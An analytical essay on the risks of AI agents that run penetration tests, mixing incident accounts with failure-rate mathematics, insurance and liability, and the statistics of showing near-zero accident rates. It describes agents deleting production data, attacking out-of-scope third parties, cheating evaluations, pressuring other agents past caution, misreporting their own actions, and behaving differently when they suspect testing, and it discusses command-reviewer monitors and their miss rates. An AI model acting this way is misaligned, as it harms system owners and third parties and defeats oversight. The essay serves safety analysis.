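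The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model explaining an earlier command usually has little to go on except the text of the conversation. By then, that text included the command, its result, the rules the agent was supposed to follow and an accusing question. The agent could have written much the same confession whatever had led to the command. What an agent says after an accident can also be false, as Lemkin discovered when he restored his data.

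Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, and the laboratories rely heavily on it. It can still mislead, so "believed" below means what the agent treated as true in its reasoning.

### Mistaking a real system for an exercise

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and it called that "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof of staging. When automated scanners began to install the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise too.

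The model was in a difficult position, though its reasoning sounds silly. Anthropic had told it that there was no internet, and Anthropic points out that exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target isn't necessarily real. An agent testing the web shop could mistake production for staging in the same way. If its instructions said it was working on a copy, a table full of plausible customers would look like good test data.

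Agents don't always stop when they realise the target is real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real in all four of its runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Only the internal research model stopped, after noticing that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that this was the newest of the three models, but warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison, because the models faced different exercises and saw different clues.

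### Guessing instead of checking

Even without the agent's confession, the facts at PocketOS suggest that it guessed. According to Crane, the agent was working on a test environment when it deleted a volume that held production data. If it had checked what the volume contained, it would have had no obvious reason to delete it. Checking would have been easy, since the agent was working for the owner and could have asked.

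An exploiting agent has a harder time, because it usually has no documentation for the target and has to learn by trial and error. This works well when the input only reads data, since a wrong guess just wastes time, but a `DROP TABLE` probe can delete the table if the agent has guessed wrong.

Kiro's reasons are less clear from Docker's account. The agent may have chosen to rebuild the system because it wrongly assumed that nobody was using it, or because it knew that people were and gave this too little weight.

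### Carrying on past an obstacle

Several of these cases began when an agent got stuck. The PocketOS agent had a credential that didn't work. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and went looking for another. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried several ways to get the money, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

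According to OpenAI, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the Hugging Face incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to increasingly risky strategies as they put in more reasoning effort.

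Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating. But they had read about the exercise online and believed that the scoring would also check whether they had found the flag by the intended route. In many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag, but this didn't improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check the route. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face had already concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

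A mistaken belief about the environment explains much less here than in Anthropic's incidents. The reasoning OpenAI published in August contradicts Fortune's July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, called this "arguably unauthorized", and carried on because the goal was to find a solution. Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. So an agent's caution can fail under pressure from other agents, which matters for products that run several agents on one test.

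A well-defended system blocks most attempts in a penetration test, and "we couldn't get in" is a useful result for the owner. An agent that treats this result as a failure will keep looking for another way in, and the remaining ways tend to be riskier.

### Habits from practice

Developers train and evaluate these agents largely on exercises. AWS, for example, tested its agent on CVE Bench, a collection of known flaws to exploit. tl;dr sec reports that the agent solved 92.5% of the tasks when it had capture-the-flag instructions and a check on its progress after every step, and 80% without them. In such exercises, the data is usually fake and someone can reset the machine afterwards. If the score depends only on reaching the goal, an agent loses no points for damaging the target along the way.

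OpenAI has some evidence that training can strengthen bad habits. During one of the training runs that contributed to its research model, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in its security evaluations. This evidence is about cheating, but if training can also strengthen destructive habits, that could explain why AWS's agent sometimes chose `DROP TABLE` despite its instructions. Nobody has shown that this is the reason.

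Peña's experience at Armadin supports this. His team had to add rules of engagement and other context to stop its agents from constantly hunting for flags. He told Axios that on a real network, "you're not going to find a flag, you're going to find a database."

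## Why is a low failure rate not low enough?

In the evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, its models broke into real systems about once in 23,500 runs. That failure rate would be good for most software, but the models still broke into the systems of three organisations.

Developers of exploitation agents tend to want destructive actions to be much rarer than that. In Sequoia Capital's interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor compares an early version of XBOW's agent to an overeager teenager who finds a SQL injection and shows off by dropping a table. He says doing this on a customer's system would be catastrophic. In a June post, XBOW (2026) calls it critical to prevent any such tool from harming its target. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers that check each command before an agent runs it. They recommend a stricter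 setup for cases where "a single executed violation is unacceptable".

None of these statements comes with a number. The argument behind them has four premises: agents run a great many commands, one bad command can cost far more than the test is worth, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and other people pay for those mistakes. All four are open to objections. (The rates, test counts and dollar amounts below are illustrative unless they come with a source.)

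### Exposure

Suppose each command has the same small probability p of being destructive and unwanted, and that commands are independent of each other. The chance that one command is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that N commands are all fine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance of at least one bad command is:

`1 − (1 − p)^N`

Take an agent that issues one bad command in 100,000 and needs 2,000 commands for a test. The formula gives 1 − 0.99999^2000, so about 2% of tests contain a bad command. A company that runs 5,000 of these tests a year runs 10 million commands, and it should expect about 100 bad ones. Making the agent a hundred times safer helps less than one might hope:

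| Bad commands | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

The figure of 2,000 commands is plausible for a thorough test. The agents that Caldwell and colleagues studied made 6 to 170 tool calls per run, with an average of 49. (A tool call is usually one command or one request.) XBOW (2026) counts a part of the target as covered only after at least four agents have assessed it. If a site had ten parts and four agents attacked each, with an average of 49 tool calls per agent, the test would take 1,960 tool calls.

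The number of tests is also likely to grow. De Moor says companies order a penetration test only once or twice a year because it is slow and expensive, and he wants them to test after every code change. With the agent above, a company that tests once a year has a 2% chance of at least one bad command that year, which rises to 65% if it tests every week.

The formula treats all commands alike, but it still gives the right expected number of bad commands as long as p is the average over all commands. In practice, asking a server for its version number can hardly destroy anything, and most of the danger comes from a few commands late in the test. Bad commands may also come in bunches, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation can issue several in a row. Bunching doesn't change the expected number of bad commands, but it does reduce the number of tests that go wrong. If bad commands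 always came in groups of ten, about 10 tests a year would contain them instead of 100, but each of those tests would contain ten.

The objection that the rate wouldn't stay constant is harder to answer. A competent company would investigate the first accident and change its agent, so it would probably never reach 100. But it may also replace the underlying model several times a year, and each new model can make new mistakes.

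### Lopsided losses

De Moor puts the typical price of a human penetration test at around $18,000. Suppose a test is worth $20,000 to the owner of the web shop and an accident would cost $20 million. Testing breaks even if one test in 1,000 causes an accident, because the expected loss per test is then $20,000. At 2,000 commands per test, that is one accident in two million commands.

An obvious objection is that most accidents don't cost anything like $20 million. The available data support this. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analysed 3,792 losses from a commercial database of cyber incidents. Two of their categories resemble an agent's accident, and a third covers break-ins by people who meant to steal data:

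| Cause of loss | Cases | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in maintaining or operating IT systems | 57 | $18.76 million | $0.82 million |
| Errors in processing orders, payments and similar | 39 | $86.36 million | $2.60 million |
| Malicious data breaches | 719 | $24.94 million | $0.53 million |

For errors in maintaining or operating IT systems, the median loss, the one in the middle when losses are ranked by size, is less than a twentieth of the average. If the shop's owner used that median instead of $20 million, the break-even point would be one loss in 41 tests, a much easier standard to meet. Even the median may be too high for a typical accident, because fewer than 3% of the incidents in the database had enough information to be included, and small losses are easy to keep quiet.

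An owner who plans for the median incident ignores the large ones that make up most of the total loss. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied how many people's personal data each incident exposed. It found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an incident of at least size V falls as 1/V^b, with b around 0.7. Incidents ten times as large are then only about five times as rare, so large incidents account for more of the total than small ones do.

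When b is below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the average of past losses never settles. It drifts for years and then jumps when a bigger loss arrives. Malavasi and colleagues found tails this heavy in most categories of financial loss too. Real losses have a ceiling, since a shop can't lose more customer records than it has, but a few quiet years will probably still make the risk look smaller than it is. Both datasets consist largely of leaks and break-ins, so the exact value of b may not apply to databases that a tester deletes.

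Even a correct average can mislead when a single loss could bankrupt the company. Suppose one test in 2,000 causes a $20 million loss, and the company is worth less than that. The expected loss per test is $10,000, half of what the test is worth, so every test seems worth running. But the first such loss would close the company, and if it tests every week for ten years, the chance of that is 23%. The average across many such companies is still a gain, but the bankrupt ones can't benefit from later tests.

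Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build a general argument on this problem, which probability theorists call ruin. A person who takes a tiny risk of ruin again and again will almost certainly be ruined eventually. They conclude that people shouldn't weigh ruin against benefits, and should refuse any action that could cause it.

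Taleb and colleagues explicitly limit the strict rule to harm that spreads and that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. The bankruptcy of a web shop is local, so the strict rule doesn't carry over directly to an agent exploiting the shop's systems. The mathematics of ruin is still a good reason for the owner to keep the risk well below the break-even point, but it doesn't justify refusing every test with some chance of disaster.

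### Shared mistakes

A testing company may run the same version of a model for all its clients. Suppose a new version tends to try always-true conditions on the delete page of a popular shop platform. Every shop on that platform that books a test in the following week could lose its orders. A human tester with the same habit would endanger only their own clients.

Shared mistakes make accidents cluster without changing their average number. With independent mistakes, a company that expects 100 bad commands a year will usually see between 80 and 120. If the mistakes come from rare faults that every copy of the agent shares, the company could see none for nine years and 1,000 in the tenth, so it could learn little about the risk from the first nine years.

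Insurers worry about AI failures that cause many losses at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. The insurer Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many clients at the same time. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from a reinsurance broker. Insurers who want to exclude AI claims have an interest in stressing the danger, but a thousand simultaneous losses would be hard for anyone to pay for.

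Using models from different companies would help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Neither study tested agents attacking live systems.

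*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a good objection to this kind of evidence. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, so how much of their agreement is excessive depends on how often one assumes independent models would agree. This matters for explaining the errors, but less for a client or an insurer, because the losses still occur together if every agent misjudges the same unusual database, whatever the reason.

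Human testers share mistakes too. They take the same courses and use the same tools, and many learned `OR 1=1` from the same tutorials. It is a reasonable guess that their mistakes match less closely than those of identical copies of an agent, but nobody seems to have measured how closely they match.

One advantage of a shared mistake is that the company can correct it everywhere at once, whereas a thousand human testers would each have to learn the lesson. But someone has to notice the mistake first. A company that runs 5,000 tests a year runs nearly 100 a week, and some damage, such as that from a second-order injection, may not appear until after the test.

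Competition could make the problem worse. Every client has a reason to choose the agent with the best safety record, and if they all do, they will all use the same agent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. When decision-makers all adopt the same rule because it looks best to each of them, everyone can end up worse off than if they had relied on varied, less accurate judgements. The result concerns decisions such as hiring, so it applies here only by analogy.

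### Other people pay

If an agent empties the web shop's database, the shop loses its orders, and customers may not receive what they paid for. The testing company loses a client and may also lose a lawsuit. Caldwell and colleagues also note that a third party suffers the harm when an agent leaves its authorised scope.

Limits on liability affect how much risk the testing company will accept. Suppose it can save $5,000 a test by leaving out a safeguard, and this adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $20 million loss. The added loss averages $10,000 a test, so leaving the safeguard out loses money overall. But if the contract limits the company's liability to its $20,000 fee, the company's expected cost is only $10 a test, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

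AI model suppliers also limit their liability. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all cap theirs at twelve months of fees and accept none for indirect losses, such as a customer's missed sales. A testing company that builds on one of their models may therefore recover little from the supplier, however much it owes the shop.

The shop's own insurance may not help either. Tom's Hardware reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have sought permission to exclude AI-related claims. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

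Reputation probably does keep testing companies careful, as de Moor's remark about customers suggests, because a company known for destroying clients' data could lose its clients. But reputation works best when accidents become public, and penetration tests are usually confidential. The shop agreed to the test without being able to compare testing companies by failure rate, since none of them publishes one, and the shop's customers never agreed to the test at all.

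### Four factors

So far the calculations have treated every bad command as a loss, which is too pessimistic. For an exploiting agent to destroy something for good, it has to gain a foothold on the target and propose a destructive step there. Then nothing must block the step, and the owner must be unable to recover what it destroyed. The chance of an irrecoverable loss in one test is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

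| Event | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a foothold | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| It proposes a destructive step | 1 in 25 | 1 in 50 |
| Nothing blocks the step | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The owner can't recover the loss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500,000 |

The first two rows give the same 2% of tests as before, so the agent still issues one bad command in 100,000. Over 5,000 tests a year, the company can expect one destructive step to get through, and it has a 1% chance of an irrecoverable loss. Without the checks and backups in the last two rows, a 1% yearly chance would require an agent that issues bad commands 10,000 times less often, or one in a billion.

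The overall chance of an accidental destructive action must be near zero, but it is the product of several factors, and no single factor has to be that low. The chance of gaining a foothold shouldn't be near zero, since an agent that never gets in is useless as a tester. The chance of proposing a destructive step can stay at a few per cent if the rest of the system reliably stops such steps. XBOW takes this approach, saying in *Engineering the Impossible* that it doesn't trust individual agents. It can put account-deletion pages out of reach, has a separate model examine each action, and pauses the test when the target stops responding.

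The multiplication is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities, though, and it is easy to use the wrong ones. Suppose a command reviewer (a separate model that approves or blocks each command) misses 1% of destructive commands in general. It needs to catch the ones that the agent itself failed to recognise as destructive, and a reviewer built on a similar model may miss many of these too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. If the reviewer misses 30% of the destructive commands that the agent fails to recognise, rather than 1%, the yearly chance of an irrecoverable loss rises from 1% to about 26%.

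In tests by Caldwell and colleagues, the reviewer that caught the most violations still missed 6%, which gives some idea of how far current reviewers are from 99%. These were scope violations, and not all of them were destructive.

Recovery can fail for the same reason that blocking the deletion can fail. The access that lets an agent delete the data may also let it delete the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

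The table also leaves out accidents that can happen without a foothold, such as the ping sweep that moved the robotic arm. These need a separate estimate.

### The human baseline

Duggan's accounts of industrial accidents show that people were breaking systems during tests long before agents did. It seems unfair to demand near perfection from agents when clients have never demanded it from people.

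Agents are hard to compare with human testers because few people know how often human testers cause damage. Accidents by both are hidden by confidentiality. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In the study by Caldwell and colleagues, five professional testers labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls as in or out of scope, and they were not unanimous on 11.9% of them.

If an agent replaces a human tester and runs the same number of tests on the same systems, it seems reasonable to require only that it cause no more damage per test than the human did. A stricter standard would push clients back to human testers who may be worse.

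Companies that sell agents want to run far more tests than human testers did. Suppose human testers cause a serious accident in one test in 500. A client with one test a year has a 0.2% chance of an accident that year. If an agent that has the same accident rate runs a test every week, the chance rises to about 10%. To keep the client's yearly risk at 0.2%, the agent has to be about 52 times safer per test.

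An agent's speed also adds to the risk. Ziegler says XBOW's agent took 28 minutes to match an assessment that took an experienced tester 40 hours, so it was about 86 times as fast. The comparison used 104 practice challenges, and the gap may be smaller in real tests. Still, a person who works for 40 hours has a good chance of noticing that the shop they are testing has stopped responding, or of getting a worried phone call from its owner, while the agent may finish in half an hour, before anyone looks.

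Agents may also differ from human testers in temperament, though the evidence is anecdotal. Peña told Axios that Armadin's agent is "relentless" and will "want to win at all costs". Some human testers are like that too, but their employers can get to know them.

### The cost of not testing

A company that avoids security tests for fear of an accident leaves its flaws in place, and a criminal may find them first. The risk of a criminal breach also has a heavy tail, so avoiding tests doesn't remove the chance of a very large loss. In Malavasi and colleagues' data, malicious breaches cost $24.94 million on average, more than errors in maintaining or operating IT systems.

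This objection seriously weakens the break-even calculation, because a test's price of about $20,000 is a poor guide to its value. If a test lowers the shop's chance of a $25 million breach by one percentage point, it is worth $250,000. Testing then breaks even at one $20 million loss in 80 tests instead of one in 1,000. De Moor adds that software now changes much faster than once or twice a year, so a shop that tests at that pace will spend part of the year with flaws nobody has looked for.

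Owners usually have options besides a risky test or no test at all, such as a test with better safeguards or a human tester. If they had only the first two options, they should often choose the risky test. But the value of finding flaws can justify a risky step only if that step helps find them. The web shop's agent had already proven the flaw when it deleted the database, so preventing the deletion would not have reduced the owner's security.

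Some safeguards reduce what a test finds. A shop that forbids agents to touch its payment pages may miss a serious flaw there. The owner then has to weigh the risk of a rare but very large loss from an agent's accident against the same kind of risk from an undiscovered flaw, with poor data on both.

### How near to zero?

Some risk remains as long as anyone runs tests, and trying to remove it can make the tests useless. The reviewer that missed only 6% of violations also stopped 19% of all tool calls, most of them harmless. At that rate, a test of 2,000 commands would be interrupted about 380 times. An ordinary test would probably have fewer interruptions, because these tasks were designed to tempt agents out of scope, but a person who has to approve hundreds of commands will stop reading them carefully.

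British safety law addresses the same problem by requiring employers to reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the definition to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be required even if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit. The larger the risk, the greater the disproportion has to be before the employer can refuse the measure.

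In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously worthwhile. HSE also says that ALARP doesn't mean zero risk, and that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has done everything required.

ALARP covers workplace health and safety, and HSE's guide doesn't apply it to deleted databases. But it suggests a sensible way to decide which safeguards an agent needs. A ban on dropping tables is hard to refuse under any standard because it sacrifices almost nothing. As XBOW explains, a command that makes the database pause once can prove the same SQL injection. XBOW argues more generally that whoever defines success for the agent can define it as something harmless and still leave the agent free to choose its attack.

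If a human had to approve every command, 2,000 approvals at a minute each would take 33 hours, almost as long as the human assessment that the agent was supposed to replace. That much work is probably grossly disproportionate to the risk for a small web shop with good backups, but it might not be for a gas pipeline.

A near-zero failure rate is also unnecessary when the damage is small and recoverable. Suppose one test in 200 takes an online shop down for ten minutes and loses it $2,000 in sales. That adds $10 to the average cost of a test, and few owners would pay much to avoid it. But the client has to decide in advance which damage counts as small, because the same ten-minute outage could force a hospital to divert ambulances.

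## How often does it happen, and can testing show that the rate is near zero?

Nobody seems to have published how often an exploiting agent's commands on live systems are destructive and unwanted. The published rates measure related things, such as how often coding agents overwrite their users' work or act outside their scope, and some are alarmingly high. The most reassuring result comes from a handful of closely watched tests, far too few to show that the rate is near zero.

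### Coding agents and other people's work

OpenAI has tested several of its models for accidental destruction. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. So OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

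OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the first three scores below, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the rest. (Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.)

| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
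| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 |

A score of 0.83 presumably means that the model did damage in 17% of tasks. OpenAI deliberately plants user changes and data where the model is likely to overwrite them, so the scores don't show how often models do damage in ordinary work, and they can't be converted into a rate per command. Neither system card gives the number of tasks, so small differences between models may be noise. The drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol may also reflect a change in instructions, because earlier models had extra instructions to be cautious and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

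A model can avoid damage by not completing its task. When OpenAI gave credit only if the model also completed the task correctly, Sol's score fell from 0.83 to 0.44, the same as GPT-5.5's. So in about 39% of tasks, Sol kept the data safe but did not complete the task correctly.

OpenAI also ran a harder test that resembles the clean-up at the end of a penetration test. After a long session, the model had to undo its own changes and leave the user's work intact. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.18 for preserving the user's work, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score of the three on the standard test and the worst on this one, so a good score on one test of destructiveness is weak evidence of a good score on another.

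OpenAI also simulated ordinary use for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. This improvement is relative to a model that, according to the security company NeuralTrust, took severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in an earlier simulation. That category included deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data, so even an exact count wouldn't give the rate of destructive actions.

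### Penetration tests on a live network

The best field evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents and ten human professionals attacked a university's live computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it could cause an outage, lock people out or permanently destroy data. They observed no unsafe or out-of-scope activity by any participant, human or AI.

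Only five of the agent runs got far enough to be informative. Two used the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, and lasted 16 hours each. The other three used simpler agents that stopped much earlier. Two other agents refused the task, and a third stalled during reconnaissance.

Five clean runs are weak evidence of a low accident rate, because an agent that caused accidents in 45% of such runs would still have a 5% chance of five clean ones in a row. Lin and colleagues also ran 20 shorter trials in which ARTEMIS looked for specific flaws, but by the same standard even 25 clean runs are compatible with an 11% accident rate. The ten professionals' clean record is compatible with a 26% rate, so the study can't show whether people or agents are safer.

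Lin and colleagues also worked under unusually favourable conditions. Someone watched every agent session, ready to stop it, while a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. A company that sells thousands of tests a year is unlikely to supervise each one this closely.

An agent's own report is an unreliable way to count accidents. ARTEMIS sometimes reported logging in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page. An agent that misreads a failed login could also misread a crashed service. Ho avoided this problem by using automated checks, which the targets passed 85% of the time on average.

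Research benchmarks don't show how often agents accidentally cause damage. He and colleagues found that most measure only whether an attack succeeded, and none of the 19 in their survey used a live target.

### Attacks outside the scope

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published two rates for a related failure. In August 2026 it reported unsanctioned live actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4.5% and 14%.

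In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of its runs in a simulation, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Astra wrote the code, created fake identities and pushed the malware into software repositories.

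The institute ran these tests with safeguards switched off, so a product with its safeguards on should do better. An out-of-scope attack also doesn't necessarily destroy anything. Astra had a better record in OpenAI's simulation, probably because that simulation used ordinary coding work while the institute's tests used hacking. The hacking result is more relevant to a penetration testing company.

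### The rule of three

Suppose a company runs its agent for n commands and sees no destructive ones. If the true failure rate is p, and commands are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the data rule out any rate that would give so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still standing is the one for which

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

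The table applies it to the imaginary testing company from earlier, which runs 5,000 tests a year with 2,000 commands each:

| Rate to support | Clean commands needed | Tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 11 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 15,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 million | 300 years |

The company could run many copies of the agent in parallel on practice targets. At one command per second, one copy would take 95 years to run three billion commands, but a thousand copies could finish in 35 days. It would be harder to find enough realistic targets for 1.5 million tests and to notice reliably when a target has lost data. If all thousand copies attacked the same practice shop, the results would mostly show that the agent doesn't damage that shop.

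One accident also raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the company then changes the agent to prevent a repeat, the count of clean commands should, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier commands are evidence about a different agent.

### What aircraft engineers found

Aviation was first to face the problem of showing by testing that a failure rate is near zero. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, one computer would have to run for about 342,000 years without such a failure to support that rate.

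In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) asked whether software could be shown to fail extremely rarely without testing it for an impractically long time. One approach they considered was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and run them side by side. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that independence can't be assumed, because programmers working separately may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Showing that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication suggests takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

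The objection applies to the four factors multiplied earlier to get the chance of an irrecoverable loss. Each factor is easy to measure by itself. For example, if a check stops 300 destructive commands in a row, the rule of three supports a miss rate below 1%. But the commands have to come from the agent, not be obvious deletions that engineers made up.

Still, the company is better placed than Butler and Finelli's aircraft engineers, because the destructive commands it needs are fairly common. In the earlier example, its agent proposes 100 a year, so the company could collect 300 in three years, while three billion clean commands would take 300 years. However, the 300 destructive commands would test only the check, not the agent or the backups.

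Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident someone should be after a period without failures. If the person starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, the chance of going another s hours without failure after t clean hours is roughly

`t / (t + s)`

So a program that has just had a clean year has only a 50% chance of another. It would need nine clean years in a row to have a 90% chance that the next year is clean too.

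Well-made software can be extremely reliable even if nobody can demonstrate it. Engineers usually have evidence beyond test results. They know how carefully a team worked and how similar programs have behaved, and they may have mathematical proofs about parts of the code. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence useful, but too weak to bridge a gap of several orders of magnitude. It is weaker still for an AI agent, because nobody can inspect a language model's billions of numerical parameters and prove that it will never send `DROP TABLE`.

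### Why agents are harder to test

Aircraft software at least keeps doing the same thing in the same circumstances. Agents break several assumptions behind the rule of three.

Commands within one test aren't independent, because bad ones can come in bunches. After 150 clean tests, the company can still say that probably no more than 2% of tests go wrong. But if each test that goes wrong contains ten bad commands, the rate per command could be as high as 1 in 10,000, ten times the figure in the table.

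Targets also vary a great deal. Suppose one shop in 1,000 has a product page that runs a hidden `DELETE`, and the agent would empty a table there every time. A company that tests the agent on 150 shops has an 86% chance of including none of these. It would then see no accidents of this kind, even if the agent ran more commands on the same 150 shops.

Ho tried to measure how much the target matters. He attributed 75% of the variation in his safety scores to the model, 3% to the scenario and 22% to the particular combination of the two. The 22% reflects some models doing better in one scenario than the other in ways that an overall ranking would hide, but it also includes chance, since each model had only one run per scenario. With only two scenarios, the exact percentages don't mean much.

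Frequent model releases also make this testing harder. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, with three other models in between, or about one new model every seven or eight weeks. To collect three billion clean commands before the next model arrived, a company would have to run about 660 every second. It could count some of the old model's record towards the new one, but Sol's lower avoidance score suggests that it shouldn't count much.

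A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The true share could be higher, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it in writing, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

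People usually worry that a model will behave better during a test, which would make the measured rate too low. For exploiting agents, the measured rate can also be too high, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may drop a practice shop's database tables when it would have left a live shop's alone. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after convincing itself that the environment was staged. A high rate in a sandbox could therefore overstate the danger, but it would be reckless to assume so, since agents also mistake live systems for sandboxes.

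A large number of clean runs may include few that help estimate the rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported no deleted data in the real systems its models had broken into. Only six of those runs are known to have broken into a real organisation's systems, and four of the six attacked the same website. Six clean runs are compatible with a deletion rate of up to 39%. Dividing three by all 141,006 runs would give a misleading upper bound of 1 in 47,000.

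### Counting near misses

A company can detect a change in risk much faster if it counts near misses as well as accidents. A near miss is a destructive command that something blocked, or that ran and by luck did no harm. At the imaginary company, the agent proposes about 100 destructive steps a year and one gets through. If a new model doubled both numbers, the company would see about two accidents a year instead of one, and might need a decade to be sure that anything had changed. But it would see about 50 proposals in the first three months instead of 25.

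NeuralTrust says OpenAI caught three real incidents by monitoring its own staff's agents and later published them, including a destructive clean-up on "unnamed machines". No penetration testing company seems to publish a count of such incidents, although those with a command log and a working check could produce one fairly easily.

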